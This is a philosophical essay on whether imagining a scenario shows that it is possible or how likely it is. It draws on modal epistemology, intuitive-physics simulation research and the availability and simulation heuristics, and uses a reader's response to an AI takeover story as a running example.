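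Schoonen's problem is most serious for people who want imagination to be their basic source of knowledge about possibility. Readers of scenarios can draw on other sources, but they can't count on noticing an impossible step just by imagining it. A reader who has never heard of the conservation of energy will picture a wheel that turns forever and powers a town as easily as he pictures a water mill.

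### Everyday possibilities

Schoonen later gave imagination a more modest role. In *Core Imagination* (2025), Samuel Boardman and Schoonen ask how ordinary people know what is possible in the everyday sense. In their example, someone with a flight from Amsterdam to Dresden has just locked her keys in her car. She imagines taking a taxi, catching a train and cycling, but not the keys teleporting into her pocket or her hand passing through the car door.

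If a person simply chose to leave certain events out of her imagining, she would not learn from it that they were impossible. Boardman and Schoonen, borrowing a comparison from Langland-Hassan, say this would be like trying to get richer by handing oneself a dollar. They answer that she does not choose the limits on what she imagines. They trace these limits to core cognition, a set of mental systems that operate from infancy throughout life and represent such things as objects, agents and numbers. The system for objects produces the expectations that objects are solid and move along unbroken paths. When people imagine, they simulate the workings of this system without input from the senses, so these expectations still apply.

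They cite experiments with infants as evidence. In 1986 Renée Baillargeon showed infants of six and eight months a car that rolled down a ramp and passed behind a screen. The infants were surprised if a block stood on the track, where the car would have had to pass through it, but not if the block stood behind the track. In 1995 Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues used two screens with a gap between them. An object went behind one screen and an identical-looking object came out from behind the other, though nothing had crossed the gap. When the researchers then removed the screens, the infants responded to a single object moving all the way across as something new, which suggests that they had thought the earlier event involved two objects.

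Studies of what people call possible are consistent with this account. By the age of four, children say that cleaning a closet could happen in real life and that walking through a wall could not. Adults agree, even when given time to reflect, and often explain that walls are solid.

These findings support the proposal only in part. The infant experiments concern what infants expect to see, and the claim that imagination inherits the same expectations is a further hypothesis. The later studies show that people's judgments match these expectations, but the expectations could still be wrong. For example, quantum mechanics arguably allows one solid object to pass through another, though with a tiny probability.

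Boardman and Schoonen reply that such events are not possible in the everyday sense. A father in IKEA says that a sofa can't fit into the living room because the entrance is too narrow. If the mother answers that he just has to phase it through the wall, as quantum mechanics permits, she has missed his point. He was talking about situations that are in some sense normal, though Boardman and Schoonen admit that it is unclear how to analyse "normal".

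They do not claim that core cognition excludes everything impossible. When a man's car breaks down, his belief that his wife has no Ferrari, not core cognition, prevents him from imagining that she arrives in one. If she buys one, he can imagine it next time. Most of what matters in the longer scenarios also depends on beliefs of this kind. A bank run and an AI takeover are both consistent with the solidity of objects. To know whether they are possible in the everyday sense, people need beliefs about banks and computers. They also need a view of what counts as normal, which is much of what they disagree about in the case of AI.

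### Knowing and grasping

If people need so many other beliefs, they might not need the image at all. Kriegel argues in *Imagination, Modal Knowledge, and Modal Understanding* that, strictly speaking, they don't. Someone who has the concepts of a pig and of flying can reflect on what each involves, find no conflict, and conclude that a flying pig is possible (setting aside the laws of nature) without picturing one. Kriegel calls this the problem of epistemic preemption, because she can reach the conclusion by reasoning before she imagines anything.

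Kriegel considers whether imagining might be a second, independent way to justify the same belief. He objects with the example of a woman who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because she keeps putting two pairs of apples into a picnic basket and finding four. She has some evidence, but she has missed that the sum could not have come out differently. Kriegel thinks a person who relies on an image of a flying pig has a similar gap in her justification, because what is possible in this sense is necessarily possible, and the image does not show that. He also does not think people need imagination to know, for example, that water is H₂O, since they learn such facts from chemistry and then reason about them.

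Kriegel concludes that images contribute understanding rather than knowledge. A pupil may learn from her teacher that the sun is 1.3 million times larger than the Earth without really grasping what this means. If the teacher then puts an apple seed beside a basketball, the pupil gains no new evidence, but she now understands what she already knew. Likewise, someone who became able to form mental images for the first time after surgery might picture a flying pig and exclaim that she now sees what it means for one to be possible.

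This fits the reader of the AI story. He may have accepted for years that a takeover was possible but grasped only that evening what it would involve. That change can feel like a discovery, so he could easily mistake it for new evidence, but the pupil got no new evidence from the basketball either.

Kriegel's account of knowledge is less convincing outside his own examples. The traveller can't learn whether her suitcase fits in the locker just by reflecting on the concepts of a suitcase and a locker. She needs to know their sizes, and she may well use an image to compare them. Even in the pig example, the thinker concludes that the scenario is possible because she looked for a conflict and found none. Someone who reflects on the concept of gold may likewise find no conflict with atomic number 78, although gold's atomic number is 79.

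### When imagination fails

In *An Imaginative Person's Guide to Objective Modality*, Lam contrasts imagination with perception. Suppose I imagine a talking donkey, conclude that one is possible, and then learn that I could imagine it only because someone had drugged my drink. Lam thinks that I still have my reason to believe that talking donkeys are possible, and that the same holds if a neurosurgeon produced the imagining by stimulating my brain. But if I learn that I have eaten hallucinogenic mushrooms, I lose my reason to believe that the spider I seem to see is real.

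Suppose that I try to imagine something, fail, and conclude that it is impossible. If I then learn that I failed because of a brain injury, I lose my reason for that conclusion. So the cause of a failure to imagine something can undermine that failure as evidence of impossibility, whereas a successful imagining is evidence of possibility whatever its cause.

Lam explains the asymmetry with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that a person who believes that a claim has an objective chance of x should have credence x in it. Suppose that a rational person thinks there is evidence that talking donkeys are possible. By Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a credence of exactly zero, so her credence that they are possible must already be above zero. The Principal Principle then requires her to think that there is some chance that they are possible. Lam holds that to have a non-zero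 chance is simply to be possible, so she must think it possible that they are possible. He adds a rule of modal logic, in which ◊ means "possibly":

◊◊p → ◊p

By this rule, she must conclude that talking donkeys are possible. Evidence of possibility is therefore conclusive, and information about its origin cannot weaken it. A parallel argument would make evidence of impossibility conclusive too, but it needs the stronger rule that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Lam rejects that rule, and so prefers the modal logic S4 to the more popular S5.

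The explanation assumes that imagining is conclusive evidence of possibility, which means that nobody ever imagines anything impossible. Lam therefore accepts that people who think they have done so are mistaken about what they imagined. Kripke held this view, and Schoonen rejects it. The explanation also equates possibility with non-zero chance, which is doubtful given the case of the dart with an infinitely fine tip.

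The asymmetry does not depend on this explanation. An example can be valid however someone found it, but how much a failed search shows depends on the searcher's ability. If a drunk chess player finds a forced checkmate, anyone can confirm it by going through the moves, but if he finds none, he may have missed one.

However, the immunity of possibility judgments has limits. If the traveller learned that a hypnotist had planted her image of the case sliding into the locker, she would lose her reason to think that it could fit. Practical possibility depends on the actual sizes of the case and the locker, and she could no longer assume that her image reflected what she remembered of them. Lam's claim is more plausible for the possibility of talking donkeys, which does not depend on such facts.

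Someone who says "I cannot see how that could happen" is reporting a failed search. How strongly that failure suggests the event is impossible depends on whether she would have found a way if there had been one. A householder who cannot see how a burglar could open her front door without a key has very little reason to think that no burglar could. A locksmith who says the same after examining the lock for an hour has much more reason to think so.

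People can fail to imagine an event for reasons that have nothing to do with the event, such as ignorance, haste or reluctance to think about it. Gregory adds that highly unlikely scenes can strike us as odd, as many surrealist paintings do, and that we may confuse this oddness with impossibility. Boardman and Schoonen hold that adults judge an event impossible if they do not imagine it by default. If so, someone may call an event impossible just because it has not occurred to her.

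If someone says she cannot see how a computer program could control anything outside a computer, we should ask what she knows about the machines that computers already run. The same caution applies to the reader if he finishes his story and cannot see how anyone could have stopped the takeover. He has spent the evening following one route to disaster without looking for defences.

### How far the arguments reach towards probability

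Suppose one bag of 1,000 marbles contains a single red marble, and another bag of 1,000 contains 999. A person can imagine reaching into either bag and drawing a red marble. The two images can be exactly alike, but the probabilities of drawing red are 0.001 and 0.999. An argument from imagining an event to its probability would have to distinguish the two bags.

Yablo's argument cannot distinguish the bags by how likely a red draw is, because for each bag we can imagine a world that verifies the claim that someone draws red. The argument concerns only whether there is such a world and does not measure how much of the total probability such worlds have. Adding the detail van Inwagen demands would not help, since specifying the marbles' weight and temperature only makes the imagined world more specific.

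Gregory's argument does contain a probability, but of the wrong thing. If we look only at occasions when someone sees clearly in good conditions, the probability of a red draw is at least

P(it looks as if someone draws red) × P(someone draws red given that it looks that way)

The second factor is high because eyesight is reliable. We also need the first factor to say anything about how likely the draw is, but Gregory's argument establishes only that such a look could occur. For the first bag, it would occur about once in a thousand draws.

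Boardman and Schoonen seem to come closer, because everyday possibility excludes events as improbable as a sofa passing through a wall. But drawing red from either bag is consistent with every rule of core cognition. Without an account of what is normal, we cannot say whether an event with a probability of 0.001 is possible in their sense. If it is, it falls into the same class as an event with a probability of 0.999.

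Kriegel holds that the image gives a better grasp of the red draw but no further evidence about it. Lam goes further, but only to the conclusion that the draw has a chance above zero. By the Principal Principle, someone who knew the chance to be 0.001 should have a credence of 0.001. But imagining the draw does not show what the chance is, and knowing only that it is above zero does not distinguish the two bags, since this is true of both.

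Failing to imagine how something could happen can lower one's credence that it is possible, but only when combined with information that imagination doesn't supply. Suppose that half of all locks of a certain kind have a weakness that lets someone open them without a key. Suppose also that the locksmith, when she tries to imagine a way in, finds the weakness nine times in ten when it is there and never reports one that isn't. If she finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. She needs records of locks and of her own work to get the one-half and nine-in-ten figures. The result is the probability that someone could open the lock without a key, while the probability of a burglary also depends on how many burglars try the door.

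## How running a scenario in the mind can show how likely an outcome is

If two bags contain different proportions of red marbles, an image of a hand drawing one red marble fits either bag. But someone who could imagine a thousand draws from each bag, with the marbles coming out as they would in real draws, could tell the bags apart by counting the red ones. People may do something like this on a small scale when they look at a badly stacked pile of plates and judge that it will probably fall. If they do, imagining can sometimes show how likely an event is as well as whether it could happen.

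### Learning from an imagined jump

Timothy Williamson gives the example of a hunter who comes to a mountain stream and wonders whether he can jump across. A failed attempt could injure him, so he imagines the jump first. The example illustrates Williamson's view that the basic function of imagining is to give people practical knowledge. The hunter chooses to imagine jumping, but not where he lands in the imagined jump. Williamson holds that once a person has set up a scenario, it develops realistically if she leaves it alone.

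This would answer Wittgenstein's objection that imagining cannot teach us about the external world because it is subject to the will. Myers adds, in *Imagination as a Source of Empirical Justification*, that reasoning is subject to the will too. People choose what to reason about and how, yet nobody concludes that they learn nothing by reasoning.

Williamson thinks evolution made imagination both realistic and selective, so that it tends to represent scenarios that matter in practice. He says an imagination that filled the mind with wildly unlikely scenarios would be almost as bad as none. But a scenario can matter in practice without being likely. A hunter who would jump safely across a stream 99 times in 100 still has good reason to imagine falling in, so he can't work out his chances from how often he imagines falling in.

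Amy Kind sets out two constraints that an imagining must meet for someone to learn from it. The reality constraint requires it to represent the world as it is. Under the change constraint, a person who imagines a change must also follow out its logical consequences. The traveller meets the first if she imagines her suitcase and the locker at their actual sizes, and the second if the suitcase stays the same size when she imagines turning it round. Kind regards both as ideals that people can approach without fully meeting them.

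Kind compares imagining under these constraints to running a computer simulation. A forecaster's program starts from today's atmospheric conditions and applies the physics of weather systems to work out tomorrow's. She thinks that if people can learn from such a program, it is hard to deny that they can also learn from a simulation they run in their heads.

The quality of the person's evidence also matters, as it did for Madelyn and her soup. Myers, in *The Epistemic Status of the Imagination*, adds that a traveller who relies on poorly grounded beliefs about the sizes is no better off than one who imagines wishfully. In his view, an imagining gets its power to justify from the beliefs and memories that shape it.

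Myers uses a comparison with a long proof to answer the objection that the traveller's beliefs and memories alone justify the conclusion. A mathematician who goes straight from the axioms to a theorem they entail, without working through the steps, is not justified in believing the theorem. Similarly, Myers argues, the traveller needs to imagine the suitcase at different angles to be justified in the conclusion.

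Miyazono and Tooming (2023), in *Imagination as a generative source of justification*, argue for the stronger claim that imagining can produce new justification, because it draws on information that inference and other ways of forming beliefs cannot access. Their evidence comes from research on mental simulation, core cognition and intuitive physics, which is people's untaught sense of how objects move. For example, a person who cannot say how liquid behaves in a tilted cup, and so cannot reason from that knowledge, may still imagine the liquid correctly.

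In a 1999 study, Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black asked people which of two cups, one narrow and one wide, they would have to tilt further before the water spilled. People told to imagine tilting the cups were more accurate than people who weren't. Those who succeed at such tasks by imagining also tend to fail when they have to answer the same question from a verbal description. This suggests that what people imagine can reflect years of handling cups, and that they may do better to trust it than the reasons they can put into words. It doesn't rule out that some other process could reach the same information.

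### The noisy Newton model

The traveller and the hunter could satisfy all these philosophers with a single run that ends in a single outcome. Psychologists have proposed a way to get from runs to probabilities. Smith (2015), in *Principles Underlying Human Physical Prediction*, describes it as the "noisy Newton" theory. The theory is that people predict physical events by means of roughly correct physics ("Newton") but are unsure about the facts to which they apply it ("noisy"). Suppose that someone looks at a tower of wooden blocks and wonders whether it will fall. On the simplest version of the theory, she does the following, probably without being aware of it:

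1. She cannot see to the millimetre where each block is, so she takes one exact arrangement from among those that fit what she sees.
2. She runs approximate physics forward from that arrangement, a small step at a time, until the blocks have come to rest.
3. She records whether the tower fell.
4. She goes back to the start, takes a slightly different arrangement, and repeats the process.
5. She reports the proportion of runs in which the tower fell.

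Smith, Hamrick and colleagues, in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference*, write the second step as

s(t+1) ~ Φ(s(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the scene at time t and Φ is the person's approximate physics. The symbol ~ means that the next state is a random pick from the range of states that Φ allows. If x is 1 for a run in which the tower falls and 0 for a run in which it stands, the estimate after n runs is

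p = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Smith and colleagues compare Φ to the software that moves objects in video games. When a character throws an ornate vase at a wall, the software may treat the vase as a box to work out when it hits, because players would rather see a believable crash immediately than wait for an exact one. The mind may take similar shortcuts.

### Block towers, honey and eye movements

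In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum tested a version of this theory. They showed people pictures of block towers and asked whether each tower would fall or stay up. They also simulated every tower 48 times on a computer. At the start of each run they shifted the blocks slightly at random, to allow for people's imprecise view of them, and then applied the physics without further randomness. The model's answer for each tower was an average over the runs, such as the average proportion of blocks that fell.

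People's judgments agreed better with these averages than with rules based on a tower's visible features, such as its height. The same model also accounted for people's judgments about which way a tower would fall and which objects would drop off a table if someone bumped it. No single rule based on features could account for all these judgments. Both the people and the model treated one stable tower as unstable. A small shift in almost any block would have brought it down, so one would expect this mistake from someone who understood the physics but saw the blocks' positions imprecisely.

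However, the study's main result is about how people judge, and their judgments could match the model closely without being accurate. Kinberg and Levy point out that Battaglia and colleagues also compared people's answers with the physics of the actual towers, and take this comparison as evidence that the answers are not very reliable. But they may be expecting too much of people who could not see exactly where the blocks were, since someone with a blurred view of a stable tower should not be certain that it will stand. A fairer test of probability judgments is whether about 7 in 10 of the towers that people give a 0.7 chance of falling do fall, and the match between people and the model does not show whether this is so.

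Later researchers extended the theory to other materials and movements. Kevin Smith and Edward Vul asked people to predict where a ball bouncing around a computerised table would go while it was out of sight. They could explain the predictions only by adding a little randomness at every step and more at every bounce, as if people allowed for imperfections in the ball and the walls. Another group asked people how much water or honey would run over a set of obstacles into a bucket. A simulation that treated the liquid as many interacting particles gave similar answers.

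A good match between people's answers and a model shows only that people judge as if they were running simulations. In 2017, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues came closer to observing the process. They showed people clips of two colliding balls, A and B, and asked whether A had caused B to enter a goal or prevented it from entering. While deciding, people often looked along the path B would have taken without A. People asked only to report what had happened did not look there.

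The evidence for the theory is strong for scenes like these, but Smith and colleagues, who review it, are not neutral, because they include all three researchers who wrote the block-tower study.

### What the count is worth

Suppose that someone runs a tower 20 times and it falls in 14 of the runs. Her estimate is 14/20, or 0.70. Another 20 runs might have given her 12 falls or 16, and the standard error measures how much such estimates scatter:

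√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

So with unlimited runs, her estimate might well settle at 0.6 or 0.8. She would need 80 runs to halve the standard error.

Running a scenario once gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, because the event either happens in that run or doesn't. However vivid the run is, it cannot show that the event has a probability of 0.7 or 0.02. The reader of the AI story has followed only one run, and the event happened in it, so it gives an estimate of 1.

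People seem to use very few mental runs per judgment. Battaglia and colleagues used 48 runs per tower to explain the judgments of a whole group, but informal analyses suggest that each person relied on between one and six. Hamrick and colleagues later asked people to predict whether a ball would pass through a hole. People took longer when the outcome was less certain, and the researchers estimated from the response times that people averaged two to four runs per decision.

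A few runs are enough for many decisions. If a tower falls in 90 per cent of runs, a person who runs it once and answers accordingly will pick the more likely outcome 90 per cent of the time. Going by the majority of three runs raises this to about 97 per cent. Vul and colleagues calculated that someone with many decisions to make and little time may do best to base each one on a single run. But four runs can produce only five estimates of the probability (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so a person who decides well this way may still estimate the probability poorly.

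Rare events are much harder to estimate this way. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is about a 98 per cent chance (0.999²⁰) that it will not appear in 20 runs. Someone who runs a situation 20 times and never sees the event therefore cannot tell whether its probability is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 or zero. She would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 event even once, and nobody imagines a situation that many times.

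An obvious remedy is to steer the runs towards the event. Suppose that a tower on a kitchen table falls only if someone bumps the table, which happens on one evening in 1,000. If she starts every run with a bump, she may see the tower fall in 14 of 20 runs and learn that a bump brings it down about 70 per cent of the time. But she cannot count these runs as ordinary evenings. The probability that the tower falls on a given evening is 0.001 × 0.7, or 0.0007, and she has to get the 0.001 from somewhere else because she put the bump into every run herself.

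An author sometimes chooses an event because the plot requires it, even if it is unlikely. To correct for this, a reader would have to know which events the author chose for that reason and how likely each would otherwise have been, and the story seldom contains that information.

Adding more unsteered runs reduces only the error that comes from having too few. If the traveller imagines boarding the larger aircraft 100 times, her estimate will be close to 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.02, but the probability that her suitcase fits is 0.725. She should instead imagine the larger aircraft in 70 of the runs and the smaller one in 30. She can then expect the case to fit in about 66 or 67 of the first group and 6 of the second, for a total of 72 or 73 runs in 100.

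### Where imagined physics goes wrong

The method also fails if the imagined physics is wrong, and Kinberg and Levy argue that it often is. In a classic experiment, researchers asked people to predict the path of a ball that shoots out of a curved tube. Once it leaves the tube, no force pushes it sideways, so it travels in a straight line. Many people, including some who had studied physics, thought it would keep curving. Similarly, an object dropped by someone who is walking keeps moving forward as it falls, but people tend to think it will fall straight down.

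James Todd and William Warren found in 1982 that people's accuracy in comparing the masses of two colliding objects depends heavily on whether both were moving before the collision. When both had been moving, people were right up to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. When one had been at rest, people tended to overestimate the mass of the moving object, and in some conditions fewer than 30 per cent of their answers were right, which is worse than guessing.

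Kinberg and Levy stress that philosophers' favourite examples are of this kind. Myers has used a tower of bricks, and Williamson a rock rolling down a mountainside. A rolling rock is physically much like a rolling wheel, and the psychologist Dennis Proffitt and his colleagues called people's intuitions about wheels "terribly muddled".

In one of the two main replies from defenders of intuitive physics, Smith and colleagues suggest that the curved-tube errors come from a different mental system. Most studies that found such errors used abstract diagrams or asked people to explain physical principles, which may call for reasoning from rules. In his thesis, Smith had people catch or release a ball swinging on a pendulum, and had them draw the path it would take. He concluded that people act on roughly accurate physics even when their explicit ideas about it are idiosyncratic and wrong.

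This reply saves the noisy Newton theory but makes it less useful for judging scenarios. If people predict well when they watch or handle objects and badly when they work from a diagram or an explanation, then someone reading a written scenario is in the worse position, because they have only a description to work from.

The other reply is that accurate physics can produce systematic errors when the inputs are uncertain. Adam Sanborn and colleagues showed that a person would make many of the collision errors if she applied Newton's laws but could not see exact speeds and assumed that things usually move slowly. Kinberg and Levy accept that such a person may be doing the best she can. But her judgments may still be poor, even when we can explain why she picked the wrong object.

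Some errors arise because people leave things out of the simulation. In a 2020 study, people rated "ball A hits ball B and ball B ends up in the goal" as more likely than "ball B ends up in the goal", which breaks the conjunction rule. Other researchers later explained this by assuming that people who hear only about ball B leave ball A out of their simulations, so they miss the collisions that would send B into the goal. This assumption let the researchers predict the size of the error across a range of scenes. If they are right, a description can change people's estimates just by changing which objects people simulate.

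Myers also cites findings in favour of imagination. People who imagined tilting the cups did better than those who did not, errors shrink when the problem is familiar or the display is richer, and practice can make imagining more reliable. He concludes that nobody can yet make a general claim about how reliable imagination is. Kinberg and Levy do not offer an overall figure either. They ask defenders of imagination to specify a domain in which it can be trusted, and they think nobody has done so. The request is fair, because changing one feature of a collision caused the drop from 95 to below 30 per cent. Accurate predictions about towers are therefore weak evidence that imagination is reliable for wheels, and even weaker evidence that it is reliable for banks.

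Williamson's evolutionary argument does not settle whether imagining a scenario shows how likely it is. Kinberg and Levy note that many evolutionary theorists connect imagination with social life, such as pretend play and practice in dealing with other people, more than with predicting physical events. Even if evolution selected imagination for accuracy, imagination needed only to be better than the alternatives at the time, given its drawbacks. Where missing a danger is very harmful, evolution can favour a system that raises mostly false alarms. Someone with such a system would imagine disasters far more often than they happened.

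Kind also supports her view by citing the inventor Nikola Tesla, who wrote that he built and improved machines in his imagination and that they then always worked as he had conceived them. Kinberg and Levy counter that Tesla admitted in his autobiography that his early ideas were "almost as a rule delusive", and that he later failed many times to transmit power without wires. After his death, a report on what he had left behind described most of the work of his last 15 years as speculative and somewhat promotional.

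### Whether imagination deserves the credit

Kinberg and Levy think that even a successful case would not show that people gain knowledge from imagination itself. They argue against Kind using her own comparison with computer simulations. Someone may have grounds for trusting a simulation because she has run it many times and found its results right, or because she understands the principles in the code and has good reason to accept them.

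The same choice arises for imagining. If the imaginer knowingly follows sound principles, she is doing ordinary hypothetical reasoning, and imagination is only where she does it, just as a blackboard is only where a mathematician works something out. If she does not know what principles her imagining follows, she needs a record of success, and Kinberg and Levy argue that the record is poor. Tesla seems to have knowingly followed sound principles. He explained his successes by saying that almost everything in engineering can be calculated in advance, and his early failures by saying that his vision had been clear but his "knowledge of principles was very limited".

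Myers objects that this sets the standard too high, because imagining can justify a belief without being a unique source of justification, just as a proof can. He also points out that people base a great many beliefs about space, objects and other people on imagining. If imagining could not justify beliefs, most of these would be unjustified, including some that Kinberg and Levy would presumably want to keep.

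Miyazono and Tooming challenge the dilemma more directly. If imagining follows principles that a person cannot state, then it is not simply explicit reasoning. But because she cannot inspect those principles, she can find out whether they are sound only by comparing her predictions with what happens, or by relying on someone else who has done so. Their argument explains how an imagined scenario could contain information that the person imagining it cannot put into words, but it does not remove the need for a record of success.

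For someone estimating a probability, it makes little difference whether the knowledge comes from imagination or from what she already knew. In either case, the proportion of her imagined runs that end in a given outcome is a useful estimate only if it reflects how often that outcome really occurs.

Kinberg and Levy still think imagination can map out possibilities, and they apply this idea to science. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that today's scientists have probably overlooked good rivals to their own theories. Kinberg and Levy suggest that a productive imagination would make this worry less pressing. For this purpose, imagining has to be inventive and reasonably consistent, but it doesn't have to be accurate, because evidence will eliminate the bad candidates later.

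Mentioning a possibility can also improve a simulation. If a person has left ball A out of her simulations, she needs someone to mention it, but she then has to find out how often it hits ball B.

### Banks, machines and other people

To learn a probability by running a scenario in her mind, a person needs a sound model of how the situation develops, starting points that occur in her runs about as often as they do in the world, and enough runs to produce a stable proportion. She also needs feedback on similar predictions, since without it she can't tell whether her model and starting points are accurate. Someone who stacks plates every day has a good model, can see how the plates are lying, and has had feedback on thousands of earlier predictions. She imagines only a few runs, but these are enough because she rarely needs to know more than whether the stack will fall.

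Social events are harder to simulate than physical ones, and the simulations are harder to check. Smith and colleagues study physical reasoning partly because researchers can calculate what a tower or a ball would really do. They say such a standard is difficult or impossible to establish for social reasoning. Kinberg and Levy leave open whether people can know other minds by imagining, but they think this would be a different process from imagining how objects move, so success with one would not carry over to the other.

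Myers cites evidence of specific errors from Heidi Maibom's review of how people imagine feelings. People misjudge how strong their future emotions will be and how long they will last, and they overestimate how similar others are to them. When they are hungry or thirsty, they tend to project that onto the person they imagine. Someone who simulates a bank run by imagining himself as each of forty depositors may therefore get forty copies of his own reaction. If he is nervous about money, the bank will fail in nearly every simulation, and that agreement will make him more confident than he should be.

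A bank supervisor who has worked through several bank runs has seen how quickly rumours spread and how depositors respond to official reassurance. She can also compare her expectations with the records of banks that survived and banks that failed. Her imagined runs could be informative about an ordinary bank in an ordinary year, but less so about the first run in which depositors can withdraw everything by telephone in a few seconds, because the starting conditions and the speed of events have both changed.

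An AI takeover as a whole fails the feedback condition, since nobody has watched one happen or watched a series of comparable situations in which one might have happened but did not. Some parts of it do have precedents. A security engineer may have a good sense of how often intruders go unnoticed, and a manager may know how slowly companies withdraw a profitable product that has gone wrong, so they can simulate those parts with some authority. But in a takeover scenario, those parts interact with systems that may be more capable than any the engineer or manager has dealt with, and neither has feedback on such interactions. People also disagree about which starting points are realistic, such as how capable the systems will be and how closely anyone will supervise them, and they cannot settle this by imagining scenarios.

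The reader could use his imagination better than he did when he read the story. He could imagine 20 scenarios with different openings, chosen to cover what he thinks the coming decades may be like, let each develop without aiming at a particular ending, and count how many end in a takeover. If two did, his estimate would be 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.07. That is a rough estimate, and the same one he had after reading the story, but it would now rest on a range of cases instead of one, and he would have learned something about what his own beliefs imply. However, he would have chosen the openings and supplied the model of how companies and AI systems behave, and he has never had the chance to check how often scenarios he imagines this way come true.

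## How ease of imagining turns into a sense of likelihood

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of an example of it or a way it could happen. They rarely imagine 20 scenarios and count how they end. Experiments on this habit suggest how the reader of the AI story could have raised their estimate from 2 in 100 to 10 in 100 in one evening without learning how often anything happens.

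### The availability heuristic

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the availability heuristic, in which a person judges how common or likely something is by how easily she can bring examples or associations to mind. To estimate the divorce rate in her town, she may try to recall divorces among people she knows. To estimate a politician's chance of losing an election, she may think of ways he could lose support.

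People can judge how easy it would be to produce examples without producing them. Tversky and Kahneman showed 42 people grids of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from each in two minutes. For other grids, they made the words instead. Across 16 grids, the average estimates and the average numbers of words made had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. In a similar test with categories such as flowers and Russian novelists, the correlation was 0.93. So people judge ease quickly and well, and when judging likelihood by ease misleads them, it is usually because they draw the wrong conclusion from the ease, not because they misjudge it.

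The inference is often sound, because frequent things are generally easier to recall and imagine than rare ones. Repetition strengthens an association, and someone who uses the heuristic infers the number of repetitions from the strength of the association. A woman who has lived for 20 years in a town that floods most springs can easily remember a flood there but can't remember an earthquake. She would be right to conclude that floods are more common there.

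But how easily something comes to mind also depends on things unrelated to frequency. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K third, such as "ask". For most of the letters, 105 people chose the first position, though all five are more common in the third. A typical text has twice as many words with K third as with K first. In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

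Fame has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names, 19 of them very famous people of one sex and 20 of them less famous people of the other. People who then tried to recall the names remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Of the 99 people who instead judged whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

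The heuristic can mislead people even when they construct examples rather than remember them. Ten people can form as many committees of eight as committees of two (45 of each), because choosing eight members also means choosing two people to leave out. Yet people gave lower estimates for larger committees. Tversky and Kahneman suggest this is because small committees are easier to picture and tell apart. The committee task is closer to the reader's situation than the lists of names are, since he has no takeovers to remember and can only construct them.

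### Scenarios for events that happen once

Nobody can count how often a particular couple will divorce, the way one can count words with K as their third letter. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge how likely such an event is either by recalling similar couples or by making up stories that end in divorce. The divorce seems impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind, and probable if many do or if one is especially compelling. In a 1981 working paper, Kahneman and Tversky called judging likelihood by how easily a scenario can be constructed the simulation heuristic. A person using it relies on how easily she reached the outcome, not on the share of runs that reached it, as she would if she were estimating a probability by repeated simulation.

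The simulation heuristic can also be a reasonable guide to likelihood. If an event can happen in many common ways, someone who knows the subject will usually think of one quickly. A householder who leaves her kitchen window open every evening can easily imagine a burglar getting in, and her house really is easier to burgle than her neighbour's.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggest several ways that judging likelihood by ease of imagining could go wrong, though they offer these as speculation, not experimental results. People tend to construct simple scenarios in which only the most obvious things change. One compelling scenario can make it harder to think of others, particularly those that end differently. People also dwell on extreme outcomes, such as a plane crash or a lottery win, which makes them easier to imagine. The two also suggest that many people must have noticed that an accidental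 nuclear war seemed more likely after they saw a film about one.

In a conflict, a person knows her own plans better than her opponent's, so she may assume he will carry on as before. Tversky and Kahneman think this may be why a mediocre chess player discovers so many new possibilities when he changes sides. A story about an AI takeover could contain the same error if the systems keep devising new plans while the people who oppose them stick to their old ones. Someone could also underestimate the chance of a takeover by imagining that people respond cleverly to systems that never change their approach.

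Past experience can also limit what people imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cite Robert Kates, who studied flood plain management and found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers thought they should worry about. The managers found a larger flood hard to imagine because they had never seen one, even though one could occur.

### Imagining an outcome on request

If ease of imagining affects judged likelihood, asking people to imagine an outcome should make it seem likelier. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. He asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than students who imagined a Ford victory did. The task gave the students no new information about the election,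 so it gave the two groups no reason to differ.

Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, one of the prestigious games that follow the season. However, what they imagined did not detectably affect their predictions of the team's record. Imagining an outcome may therefore influence one judgment about it but not a closely related one.

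Earlier researchers had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal connections people create when they explain. In both of Carroll's experiments, students who imagined and explained the outcome made the same predictions as those who only imagined it. He took this as support for the availability heuristic. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a student who imagines Carter winning may think of reasons for his victory without being asked.

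In 1982, Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found similar effects for personal events. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers also asked homeowners to imagine watching and enjoying cable television, and these homeowners were more likely to subscribe when they later had the chance. This shows that imagining can affect what people do, but it is weaker evidence about probability judgments. Someone may subscribe because she has realised that she would enjoy the service, rather than because she has come to think she will probably subscribe.

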